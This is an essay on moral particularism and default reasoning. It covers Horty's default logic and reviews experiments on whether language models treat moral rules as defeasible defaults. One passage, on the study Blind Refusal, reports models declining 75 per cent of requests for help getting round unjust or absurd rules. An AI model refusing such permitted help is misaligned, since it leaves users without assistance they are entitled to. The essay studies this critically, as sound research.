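McKeever and Ridge accept that almost anything can be a reason for a belief, and that almost anything can defeat such a reason. Nobody could list everything that might defeat your reason to believe that a red-looking cup is red, yet you often know that it is. If you can know the cup is red without a complete list of defeaters, McKeever and Ridge need to explain why moral knowledge is different.

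Leibowitz adds that these generalists treat moral knowledge as a matter of registering facts and inferring a verdict from them. If it is a skill, as Lance and Little think, then a wise person may be unable to list what she responds to. He also doubts that a completed list would explain anything. A generalist can always add each counterexample to the list of defeaters, and may end up with a principle that has no exceptions but is made up of patches. Leibowitz compares this with the work of the astronomer Le Verrier, who explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing an unknown planet. Observers found Neptune where he had predicted it. He then explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by positing unseen matter near the Sun, but nobody ever found it, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

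The comparison helps generalists in one respect, since the theory that replaced Newton's was another general law. But it also shows that a patch needs support from something other than the case it was meant to fix. Generalists can provide this support if the items on the list are kinds of defeater with a common basis. Poker, Diplomacy and Bluffing then need only one entry, that the hearer has given up her claim to the truth, and this entry also covers games that nobody has invented yet. A wise person could check for a few such defeaters in an unlimited variety of situations. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the list is short. Väyrynen's survey also points out that it is unclear why the limits of human knowledge should restrict how complicated the moral facts are.

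### Horty: a logic for defaults

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Reasoning about lies is different: "she lied" supports "she acted wrongly", but "she lied, and it saved a life" may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* attributes much of the recent study of defeasible reasoning to interest from artificial intelligence researchers. Horty uses one of the resulting systems, default logic, as a theory of reasons in the article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a 2012 book of the same name.

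A theory in this logic consists of a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, then by default Y", and a priority order among the rules. Here is a small theory of lying:

- Rule 1: if an act is a lie, then by default it is wrong.
- Rule 2: if an act saves an innocent life, then by default it is not wrong.
- Rule 3: if one player tells a lie to another in a game of agreed deceit, then by default rule 1 is out of play.
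- Priority: rule 2 ranks above rule 1.

To draw a conclusion, we choose a set of rules to rely on and test whether the choice is stable. We take the facts together with the conclusions of the chosen rules, and classify every rule in the theory as follows:

- A rule is excluded if this information implies that it is out of play.
- A rule is triggered if the information implies its "if" part and the rule is not excluded.
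- A rule is conflicted if the information implies the opposite of its conclusion.
- A rule is outranked if some triggered rule with higher priority has an incompatible conclusion.

In simple theories like this one, a choice is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor outranked. In Horty's account, a fact is a reason for a conclusion when it triggers a rule that leads to that conclusion.

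For an ordinary lie, the only fact is that the act is a lie. This triggers rule 1, and no other rule interferes, so the act is wrong.

At the murderer's door, the act is a lie and it saves an innocent life. These facts trigger both rules. Relying on rule 1 alone is not a stable choice, because rule 2 ranks higher. Relying on rule 2 alone is stable, because nothing outranks it, so the act is not wrong. The facts still trigger rule 1, though, so the lie is still a reason against the act, as it is for Ross.

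In Diplomacy, the act is a lie that one player tells another in a game of agreed deceit. This triggers rule 3, which stops rule 1 from being triggered, so the fact that the act is a lie is no reason at all to conclude that it is wrong. The theory then contains no basis for concluding that the act is wrong or that it isn't. To derive that it is permissible, we can add a lowest-ranked rule that any act is by default not wrong, which changes none of the other results.

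We can handle the lie about the opponent's child by adding rule 4: if a lie concerns something outside the game, then by default rule 3 does not apply. Rule 1 is then triggered again.

| Facts | Rules at work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | Rule 1 is triggered. | Wrong |
| A lie that saves a life | Rules 1 and 2 are triggered, and rule 2 outranks rule 1. | Not wrong, but the lie still counts |
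| A lie in Diplomacy about troops | Rule 3 excludes rule 1. | No reason against the act |
| A lie in Diplomacy about a child | Rule 4 excludes rule 3, so rule 1 is triggered. | Wrong |

Adding a premise can remove a conclusion because a rule's conclusion follows only if no other triggered rule outranks or excludes it. Learning that the lie saves a life triggers another rule that outranks or excludes Rule 1, so we can no longer use Rule 1 to conclude "wrong".

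Horty's logic therefore fits the judge who treats pain as a default reason until she learns more. Adding "and the players have not agreed to deceit" to rule 1 would not change the verdicts about fully described cases, but someone who knew only that a person had lied could no longer draw any conclusion.

Horty applies the theory to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism. The theory of lying above is holistic, as is McKeever and Ridge's principle about pleasure, yet a few rules determine all its results. Schroeder thinks this explains why reasons seem so unruly. Ross held that whether an act is wrong depends on all the prima facie duties that bear on it, and Horty similarly holds that whether a fact is a reason depends on all the defaults. Schroeder says Horty can model facts that strengthen or weaken a reason, as well as enablers and defeaters. But a particularist can accept the logic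 and still deny that any finite set of default rules covers morality.

### Where the priorities come from

The verdict about the murderer depends on ranking rule 2 above rule 1. Without the ranking, relying on either rule alone is stable, so the theory supports both verdicts and gives no way to choose between them. A review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the role of priorities with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans are by default non-pacifists, we can conclude that Nixon was a pacifist only if we give the rule about Quakers priority. Rawls's complaint about Ross therefore applies to any default theory without priorities.

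Ross would object to any fixed ranking, because helping at an accident need not outrank a trivial promise once an ambulance crew is at work. Horty answers by letting default rules set the priorities too. We can add a rule that, by default, the promise has priority if others are already giving enough help. The theory then derives the ranking from the facts of each case, as Ross thought we should, though he did not think rules could do it.

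This still requires judgment, but at a different point. Rules about priority can conflict, and then they need priorities of their own. Someone has to supply the rankings at which the process stops and decide that help is "enough". Horty can fairly reply that logic never supplies its own premises, and that he aims to show how reasons interact once we have them. That is a good defence of the logic, but it doesn't show that anyone could write out the priorities for all of morality.

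Combinations of reasons cause a further problem. Suppose that a lie would save a friend some money and also spare her some worry. Each benefit ranks below the reason against lying, but together they might outweigh it. Under the definition above, only a single higher-ranked rule could defeat the rule against lying, and there is none, so the lie counts as wrong. We could add a rule for the combination, but ten considerations have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own rule. Adding up numerical weights would be simpler, but Kagan's warning about additivity applies there. *The Logic of Reasons* lists topics that Horty's work leaves out or treats incompletely, including priority relations and how reasons accumulate.

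## Whether language models behave as if they held moral defaults

If a programmer wrote Horty's rules about lying into a program, we could read the program to see how it treats a lie in the game Diplomacy. A language model contains no such list of rules. Without looking inside the model, we can only describe acts to it and observe its output, so we first need to know which outputs would indicate a default.

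### An output test

To test whether a model treats a lie as counting against an act that is acceptable overall, researchers can ask it to score the wrongness of two similar acts, only one of which includes the lie. The difference between the scores is how much wrongness the model attributes to the lie. Labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong" don't show this, because an acceptable act would be labeled "not wrong" with or without the lie.

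The scores in this table are invented. They run from −10 (clearly fine) to +10 (clearly wrong), and an act counts as wrong if it scores above zero.

| Case | Without the lie | With the lie, if lying always counts | With the lie, if the game removes the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks whether you have finished a report. You change the subject, or you lie. | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| A murderer asks where his victim is. You get rid of him in some other way, or you lie. | −8 | −4 | −4 |
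| In Diplomacy, you invade a neighbour after saying nothing, or after promising peace. | −5 | −1 | −5 |

Only the lie to the colleague comes out as wrong, whichever pattern the model follows, so its labels would be the same. The scores differ in the game. If lying always counts, the lie adds 4 in every case, which is how Ross thought his basic duties work. If the game removes the reason, the lie adds 4 for the colleague and the murderer but nothing in Diplomacy, as Lance and Little would expect. (If they are right that one doesn't owe such people the truth, it should add nothing for the murderer either.)

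A finding that a lie adds nothing in a game of Diplomacy would not refute Ross, who could say that a move in the game is neither an injury nor a breach of faith. Nor would it favour Lance and Little over Dancy, Väyrynen or Horty, who all allow a reason to vanish. But further cases can test whether the result depends on the players' agreement to deceive one another. A lie told during the game should still add something if it is about an opponent's child, or if it is told to an onlooker who has agreed to nothing. A lie in a newly invented game should add nothing if the players have agreed to deceive one another. A network whose output depended mainly on the word "Diplomacy" would probably fail these tests.

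The scale used to measure a lie's effect also matters. Researchers often use the probability that a model gives to an answer, but a probability already near 0 or 100 per cent cannot get much closer to that limit. Statisticians therefore often convert probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour. On that scale, going from 50 to 73 per cent is about as large a step as going from 95 to 98 per cent. When measured in probability, a lie that counts equally in two cases can seem to count much less in the case where the model was already nearly certain. A lie that adds nothing will show no effect on either scale, so the game is a safer test than comparing the colleague with the murderer, as long as the probability is not so extreme that no change could show up.

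Defaults also apply when a description is incomplete. A model that behaves as if it held a default against lying should call a lie wrong when given no other details, stop calling it wrong when the description includes the players' agreement to allow lying, and keep its answer unchanged when the only added detail is irrelevant, such as the colour of the players' shoelaces.

### Defaults and frequencies

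A network might do all this because of how often its training text condemns various acts. Suppose 95 of every 100 sentences about lying condemn it, but only 10 of every 100 sentences about bluffing in games condemn bluffing. A network that tracked only these proportions would condemn a lie by default and excuse a bluff. But a defeasible generalization isn't a claim about proportions, as the example of the fish eggs shows.

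To separate the two explanations, we need cases where the exceptions outnumber the instances that follow the rule. For example, a network could be trained on text from a community whose members play Diplomacy all day, so that 90 of every 100 lies in the text are moves in the game and nobody minds them. A good test question would describe a lie in an unfamiliar setting, say between two lighthouse keepers, and state that they have not agreed to any game. Asking only about "a lie" would not help, because in that community one could reasonably guess that an unspecified lie is a move in a game. A network that followed the overall proportion would approve of the lighthouse keeper's lie, while one that had learned that the players' agreement is what makes their lies acceptable would condemn it.

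Even this experiment would not exclude every statistical explanation. The network might have tracked how often the text condemns lies between people who haven't agreed to anything, which is a finer proportion. As the proportions become finer, tracking them becomes harder to distinguish from knowing the rule. The two would still differ in how far the network's behaviour extends to excuses unlike any in its training text. Researchers who test commercial models can't control that text and seldom know what is in it, so they usually approximate this test by inventing rules and situations that the text is unlikely to contain.

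### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on commonsense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They deliberately gave it no list of principles. Delphi's output was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

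On examples held out of training, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had not trained on this collection. But these examples came from the same collection as Delphi's training data, so a network that tracked frequencies should also score highly on them.

The team's other test is more relevant to defaults. They wrote 259 situations that added more and more context to a simple act, and asked people to judge them. When the added context made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change. Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate on these situations than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

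The added contexts include both kinds of exception. In one, you mow the lawn late at night but live in the middle of nowhere, so the usual reason against it, disturbing people, is absent. In another, someone kills a bear to save a child, and it is natural to think that the bear's death still matters but is outweighed. Delphi gives only a short comment and a label of good, bad or neutral, so its output doesn't show how much the noise or the death contributed to its judgement. The test therefore shows that Delphi's judgements change in roughly the right places, but not whether it distinguishes a missing reason from an outweighed one.

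Delphi also changed its judgement in some cases where it should not have. Jiang and colleagues say it made mistakes that people rarely make, and mention the phrase "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Perhaps an approving phrase at the end of a sentence affected the output much as a real excuse would. In a later version, they had a program split the sentence into parts, collect Delphi's judgement of each, add the results of ten written rules such as "do not kill", and choose the verdict that conflicted least with all of these. This corrects some errors, but the rules were supplied from outside, so the correction is not evidence that Delphi had learned those principles.

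Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, argued that Delphi must have learned some general principles if it could judge situations it was not trained on. McDowell would reject this inference, since he denied that a pupil who handles new cases must have worked out a formula. Fraser and colleagues looked for the principles by giving Delphi questionnaires adapted from psychology. Delphi agreed with every item stating that everyone's well-being matters equally, and with none stating that one may harm somebody for a greater good.

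Fraser and colleagues also explain why a model's agreement with ordinary judgements is weak evidence about its principles. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would agree, but so would someone who thinks both acts are forbidden, since killing four people is still worse than killing one. They also report an objection from Zeerak Talat and others that averaging many people's judgements tends to reproduce the majority view, which is not necessarily correct. Even if Delphi has defaults, they might only be those of the people who supplied its data.

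### When to make an exception

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, built a test around three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" into the pool at a summer camp. They wrote 148 short stories in which someone might break one of them, and took the majority opinion of the people they surveyed as the right answer. For example, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of a queue, but only 5 per cent would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours do the same.

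The swimming pool stories are especially useful because Jin and colleagues invented the rule, so training data is unlikely to contain many judgements about it. They also gave the rule a purpose, which in some stories is to stop splashes from ruining the children's paintings in a nearby tent. In one story there is no art class that day, which removes the reason for the rule. In another, a bee is attacking a child who needs to jump in quickly, which outweighs that reason. Jin and colleagues asked only whether it was all right to break the rule, but an experimenter could also run the output test on these stories by comparing a cannonball with a quiet step into the water.

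The researchers scored each model using F1, which here gives little credit for always choosing the more common answer. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scored 49. InstructGPT, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 54, and nearly 99 per cent of its errors came from applying the rule when people would have made an exception. RoBERTa-large, a smaller and older model, made the opposite error, allowing almost everything. Asked to explain its answers, InstructGPT quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances 79 per cent of the time. In some explanations, it prohibited cannonballs even when there was no art class to disturb.

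InstructGPT did worse than random guessing at judging whether an act fitted the purpose of a rule, an ability central to the skill that Lance and Little describe. Jin and colleagues tried to supply this ability by asking the model a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, before asking for a verdict. This raised the score to 64, but only to 54 on the pool stories.

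In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) gave the same stories to an early version of GPT-4, which did much better, scoring 83 without any help. The questions that had helped InstructGPT lowered GPT-4's score to 67. Language models can therefore avoid the rigid adherence to literal rules seen in the 2022 models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with several generations of stronger models, so its score is also out of date.

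In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave a model an act and asked it for circumstances that would make the act more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. Setting a fire becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. A further circumstance can reverse the effect of an earlier one, as with the match that lights again in liquid oxygen. Setting a fire is fine on a camping trip, but not if the trip is in a field of dry grass.

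Rao and colleagues began with circumstances that GPT-3 had produced, and trained another network to filter out those that human raters would reject. They used the rest to train a model with 3 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They then had the small model write more circumstances, filtered these as well, and trained it again. The resulting collection covers 115,000 acts, and people accepted about 86 per cent of a sample of its circumstances. When the final model had to give its single best answer, people accepted 71 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. The final model also scored higher than GPT-4 on an automatic measure, 86 per cent to 77, but that measure was the same filter that had selected the small model's training data, so the comparison favours the small model.

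This task requires the model to find the exception itself, which is closer to what Lance and Little mean by skill than choosing between "wrong" and "not wrong". But the raters judged only whether a circumstance made the act better or worse, not why. "To warm a freezing child" and "in your own fireplace" both make a fire more acceptable, but the child's need outweighs the risk, while the fireplace largely removes it.

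### Reasoning from a stated generalization

One way to reduce the influence of training data is to state the generalization in the question and ask what follows from it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) did this in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, testing 28 models, including GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B, on 20 patterns of reasoning. None of the patterns is specifically about morality, but many have moral counterparts. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" we may infer that Tweety flies, and from "Lying is wrong" and "That was a lie" we may infer that it was wrong. We have to withdraw the first conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, and the second if we learn that the lie was a move in the board game Diplomacy.

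Other patterns test whether a model withdraws more conclusions than an exception warrants. If heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table, we should still conclude that B is on the table. Similarly, a harmless lie in a game is no reason to doubt that a different lie, told at work, was wrong. The frequency explanation is also less plausible for the block example, since no training text could be used to determine where these blocks are.

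Several leading models did well on many of the patterns, but results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the prompt. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, by 11 per cent on average among those that had scored above 75 per cent without it. Most of the 28 models also made one of two more basic errors, either failing to distinguish what follows by default from what follows with certainty or treating "Birds fly" as if it meant that all birds fly.

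A model that reads "Lying is wrong" as "All lies are wrong" treats a default as an exceptionless principle. Lerner and Leslie think people sometimes confuse the two as well. Models trained on human writing may have picked up this confusion from it, but the experiment doesn't test this. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also used the judgments of experts in logic as the correct answers. They note that ordinary people often resist some of these inferences, particularly about an individual already known to be an exception in some other respect, so a low score on those inferences doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons worse than people do.

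Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite 2024 work by Leidinger and colleagues and by Allaway and colleagues, which found that models' reasoning with generalizations and examples is only partly non-monotonic. The models did not always drop a conclusion when new information should have led them to. In 2025, Allaway and McKeown tested 12 models on five rules of default reasoning.

These experiments test whether a model can use a generalization that the question supplies. A model could do this perfectly yet have no moral defaults of its own, just as a logician can work out what follows from "Quakers are pacifists" without believing it. Conversely, someone may have sound moral defaults but do badly at logic puzzles about blocks.

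### Context in recent moral tests

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closest to the output test, because they compared a model's judgement of the same act in different contexts. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a rule such as "do not kill" would do some good. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They then varied the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the model's supposed family. They ran each version 60 times per model, with different wordings and orders of the answers, and recorded how often the model chose to break the rule.

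In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often when the context changed, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had kept the rule more strictly shifted about as much as the others. Because this comparison is between models, it does not establish Ross's pattern, in which a new consideration adds a fixed amount whatever else is present in the situation, though the similar shifts might suggest it. The changed contexts all strengthened the case for breaking the rule, and none removed the reason against breaking it, so the experiment tests outweighing and provides little evidence about defeaters.

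These changes are also hard to treat as exceptions because Sauter and Schirmer instructed the program that wrote the new versions to keep the main outcomes the same and change only how prominent they were. The hostages are in as much danger whether or not the text mentions their "terrified screams", so a judge who gives up a rule because of the screams is responding to the description rather than to a new fact. People also do this. In a survey of 132 people, the vivid versions moved opinions by about 10 points. The family versions are different, since many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers.

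*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests more directly whether models respond to things that should make no difference. It adds unrelated text and pictures, some neutral and some unpleasant, to dilemmas about common moral rules. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Shaw and colleagues found that such emotional material can shift a model's judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in dilemmas with a fairly clear answer. If so, irrelevant material can shift a model's judgements more than most of Sauter and Schirmer's contexts did. It would then be hard to attribute a change in judgement to an exceptional situation without also checking that the judgement stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

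Models can also follow a moral default when they should make an exception. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a test in which users asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. Models from seven families declined to help in 75 per cent of their responses, often even when the response itself discussed what was wrong with the rule. *Blind Refusal* concludes that models treat all rule-breaking alike. Establishing this requires comparing the 75 per cent figure with how often the same models refuse when the rule is a good one. A model that nearly always refused in those cases would be too strict about bad rules, but it would still be treating them differently from good ones.

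Refusals are also distinct from moral judgments. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model can output that a rule has no force and still decline to help break it. Asking a model to judge an excuse for breaking a rule may therefore give a different result from testing whether it helps a user who has that excuse.

### Finding the exception

In most of these tests, the experimenter has already picked out the fact that matters. A sentence such as "the players have agreed to deceive one another" makes it fairly obvious why the lie might be acceptable. Outside experiments, the agreement may be implicit in a page of details about who sat where and what they ate, and a person with a sound default has to notice it there.

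In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked each model which features of a story mattered morally, how much each one mattered and why, what the verdict was, and what else one would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then read the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

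On 12 stories from published studies, the raters thought that four of the models identified the relevant features better than members of the public did. GPT-4o did best, with a score implying that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. Kilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 12 new stories that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time, none of the models identified the relevant features better than the public, and three did worse. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer only about 41 per cent of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

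Unlike the old stories, the new ones were unpublished and full of irrelevant detail. The models may have done well on the published stories partly because those stories were in their training data. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. Because they did this in both experiments, it cannot explain why the models did worse in the second. All six models are now out of date, and the experiment would have to be repeated with stronger ones to show whether the weakness remains.

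The question about missing information is especially relevant to defaults, because someone who condemns a lie by default should know what could change her mind. She might ask, for example, whether the hearer had agreed to be deceived. In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at saying what further information would help, but worse at identifying the relevant facts already in the story. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025 and found only three that examined whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

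### Why agreement does not reveal its basis

All but one of the evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey asked models for verdicts, and three quarters compared the verdicts with some standard, such as the majority opinion of crowdworkers. Kilov and colleagues object that predicting people's judgements is not the same as judging well. They give the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce the common mistaken belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its predictive accuracy would not show mathematical competence.

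The same verdicts can also come from very different procedures. Kwon and colleagues built a system that used GPT-4 only to extract facts from the queue, property and swimming pool stories, and left the verdict to simple explicit models. In the property stories, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's house. Here the explicit model is a formula that compares the offer with the cost of repairing the damage:

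p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

In this formula, p is the predicted probability that people will find the act acceptable, and β and γ are constants. When the offer equals β times the cost, p is one half, and p rises as the offer grows. The formula only weighs the offer against the cost, with no place for a defeater. The whole system scored 84 on Jin and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 by itself scored 83. We know how the formula reaches its answers because Kwon and colleagues wrote it down, but we can't tell from the nearly equal scores whether GPT-4 does anything similar.

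A model that agrees with people about one version of a case may not respond as they do when the case changes. Sauter and Schirmer found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the human majority in 65 per cent of the original dilemmas they compared, while OpenHermes, a small model, agreed in only 35 per cent. Yet when they added benefits or vivid suffering, OpenHermes's judgements changed more like people's than GPT-4o mini's did. Since a default consists largely in how a judgement responds to new facts, a test for defaults should measure these changes rather than agreement about fixed cases.

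In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups of people. A model's stated reasons were more often about duties and fairness when it had to reason before choosing, and more often about good consequences when it had to choose first and explain afterwards. The reasons therefore depended partly on when the model had to give them, so at least some of them are a poor guide to what produced the choice.

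Mahajan, in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), also studied the reasons that models state in conflicts of the kind that interested Ross, such as when protecting the public requires breaking a confidence. He collected 90 responses from three models (QwQ, Gemma 3 27B and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1), all of which have stronger successors. He measured how closely the responses resembled the vocabulary and standard claims of various ethical theories, and found three styles, which he calls rule-based, balanced and pragmatic. When he left out the word lists, the grouping of responses changed considerably but was still far from random. This is evidence about how models write about conflicts. A response could be full of talk about duties even if the model reached it by calculating consequences, or by reasoning about neither.

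Another complication Mahajan mentions is that some developers train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticizes its own outputs against a list of principles and then learns to avoid violating them. If such a list said that honesty matters a great deal but that role-play and games are different, a model that condemned lies by default and excused them in games might have learned this from the list rather than worked it out from examples. It could still hold a real default, since children also learn "don't lie, but bluffing in cards is fine" from being told. But its behaviour would not be evidence against McDowell, who was interested in pupils who go on correctly without ever having been given the principle. Ordinary training text raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes philosophers' discussions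 of lying to a murderer at the door and lying in Diplomacy.

Unfamiliar cases help with this problem. If a model rated lies in newly invented games as acceptable and lies to the onlookers as wrong, and its ratings did not change with irrelevant details such as the colour of everyone's shoelaces, it would very probably not be repeating verdicts it had read. None of the studies from Delphi to Sauter and Schirmer's combines such cases with scores for the same act with and without the lie. Even a model that passed this combined test might lack the explanatory asymmetry that Lance and Little describe, because a network could score both kinds of lie correctly with two independent calculations. To find out whether a network does this, researchers have to examine or alter its internal activations.

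## What is inside the network: evidence from small networks and language models

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about what neural networks might contain. The argument grew out of the question of how people learn to use the word "wrong".

### Learning from a limited number of cases

Our verdict on an act can change several times as we find out more about it. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, 2000) gives the example of a broken promise. We first think breaking the promise was wrong. Then we learn that it was necessary to save a life, and we decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict.

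A child hears adults judge a limited number of acts and can then judge new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless the acts we call wrong shared a pattern that we could describe without moral words. A finite mind could learn such a pattern, but not an endless series of unrelated cases. They conclude that if there is a pattern, someone could in principle state it, so there would be moral principles.

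In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy answered this kind of argument by saying that even if we learn moral concepts from instances, it doesn't follow that the instances are alike in a way that only a generalist can accept. Marcello Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) reports that Dancy pointed to neural networks as a possible example. A network might generalize from the cases it had learned to new ones without using any moral principle. It would still follow other rules, such as the procedure for adjusting its weights, but those rules aren't about killing or promising.

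Tsu (2020) develops this suggestion in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* with an idea from Paul Churchland. Churchland thinks people who learn a concept form a prototype, a set of central features that the most typical instances have. Other instances resemble the prototype more or less closely, and there may be no feature that all instances share. In *Rules*, he adds that a creature with a vast store of moral rules could not find the relevant ones and apply them in time to act.

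Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated the appeal to prototypes and replied that resembling a prototype is a pattern too. Suppose the prototype of a wrong act has five features, and an act is wrong if it has at least three of them. We could write this pattern as a list of the ten possible combinations of three features, joined by "or". Tsu objects that such a list leaves out degrees, because two acts can both satisfy it even though one is a much more typical wrong than the other. This is a fair criticism of the list alone, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith could also count the features and say that an act with all five is more typical than an act with three.

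Prototypes show that someone can learn a concept whose instances share no single feature, but not that there is no pattern to learn. A network that judges new cases well has presumably learned some pattern, and we can find out what kind by training a network and looking inside it.

### A network that classifies killings

*Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) tested Dancy's suggestion experimentally. As Wallach (2007) describes the set-up in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases, such as "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved", which he labelled permissible, and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money", which he labelled impermissible. The network then classified 38 further cases relatively well.

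The network was also sensitive to the choice of training cases. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things and received the same verdicts in the training set, the network could learn an unintended bias for or against one sex. For example, if most of the killers called Jack happen to have bad motives, the name helps to predict the verdict.

Guarini describes a larger version, which he calls the Moral Case Classifier, in a long article of 2013. Every case has one of two people, Jack or Jill, either killing the other or allowing the other to die. The description can add motives, of which there are six, and consequences, of which there are eight. These are typical cases, where 1 stands for permissible and −1 for impermissible:

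| Case | Desired output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money. | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge. | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved. | 1 |
| Jill allows Jack to die, and is freed from an imposed burden. | 1 |
| Jill kills Jack, and is freed from an imposed burden. | −1 |

The last two cases come from the debate about abortion. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that music lovers kidnap you and you wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys to survive. Most people think you may disconnect yourself, even though he will die. Thomson argued that a pregnancy resulting from rape is similar enough for abortion to be permissible too. Some people accept the first verdict but reject the second, because they think disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, while abortion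 kills. Guarini trained the network to give the verdicts of these people, without taking a side himself.

The network is a simple recurrent network with 57 units: eight for input, 24 "hidden" units between input and output, 24 "context" units that serve as short-term memory, and one for output. It receives a case one phrase at a time, each coded as a list of eight numbers. When "Jill" goes in, the hidden units calculate 24 values, which the network copies to the context units. When "kills" goes in, the hidden units calculate new values from that phrase and the copied values. After the last phrase, the 24 hidden values represent the whole case.

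Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In the first, the desired output stayed at zero until the whole case had been entered. In the second, the network had to classify the case while its phrases were still arriving. The second way was always faster, and it worked for some networks that he could not train at all in the first way. It is also very similar to default reasoning, because the network has to classify an incomplete description and change that classification when the next phrase arrives.

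He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. He gives no overall accuracy for the test cases, but he does report results for the two kinds that interested him most. The network classified all 33 test cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 33 of allowing someone to die to escape one as permissible. It also classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible, though he had never trained it on that case directly.

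The network classified a killing as impermissible when it had no further information, and as permissible when the killing was done in self-defence to save many innocent people. Judged by behaviour alone, this is a small moral default, though it may reflect only how many of the killings in the training set were impermissible.

### Changing a verdict

The 2006 article concluded that classification without principles might be possible, but that reclassification was "more problematic". People sometimes reclassify a case. For example, someone who thinks abortion after rape is wrong may hear the violinist thought experiment, be struck by how similar the two cases are, and change her mind. The early network could not do this. Wallach reports that it could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications, and that its designer considers this ability essential for a more developed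 artificial moral agent.

A new concept can also lead people to reclassify cases. Guarini points out that "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, so a network that works with the phrases it is given has no basis for grouping them. A person who learns the word "autonomy" may see that both acts violate it, and this kind of change is often sudden. To get the same result from Guarini's network, someone would have to rewrite the relevant training cases to mention autonomy and then retrain it, which takes a long time.

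He suggests that a second system could read the network's hidden values and reason about them. The classifier would supply quick verdicts and a sense of which cases are similar, and the second system would put the considerations into words, sometimes getting them wrong. This might explain why the violinist case surprises people. Their intuition of similarity doesn't fit the principle they thought they held.

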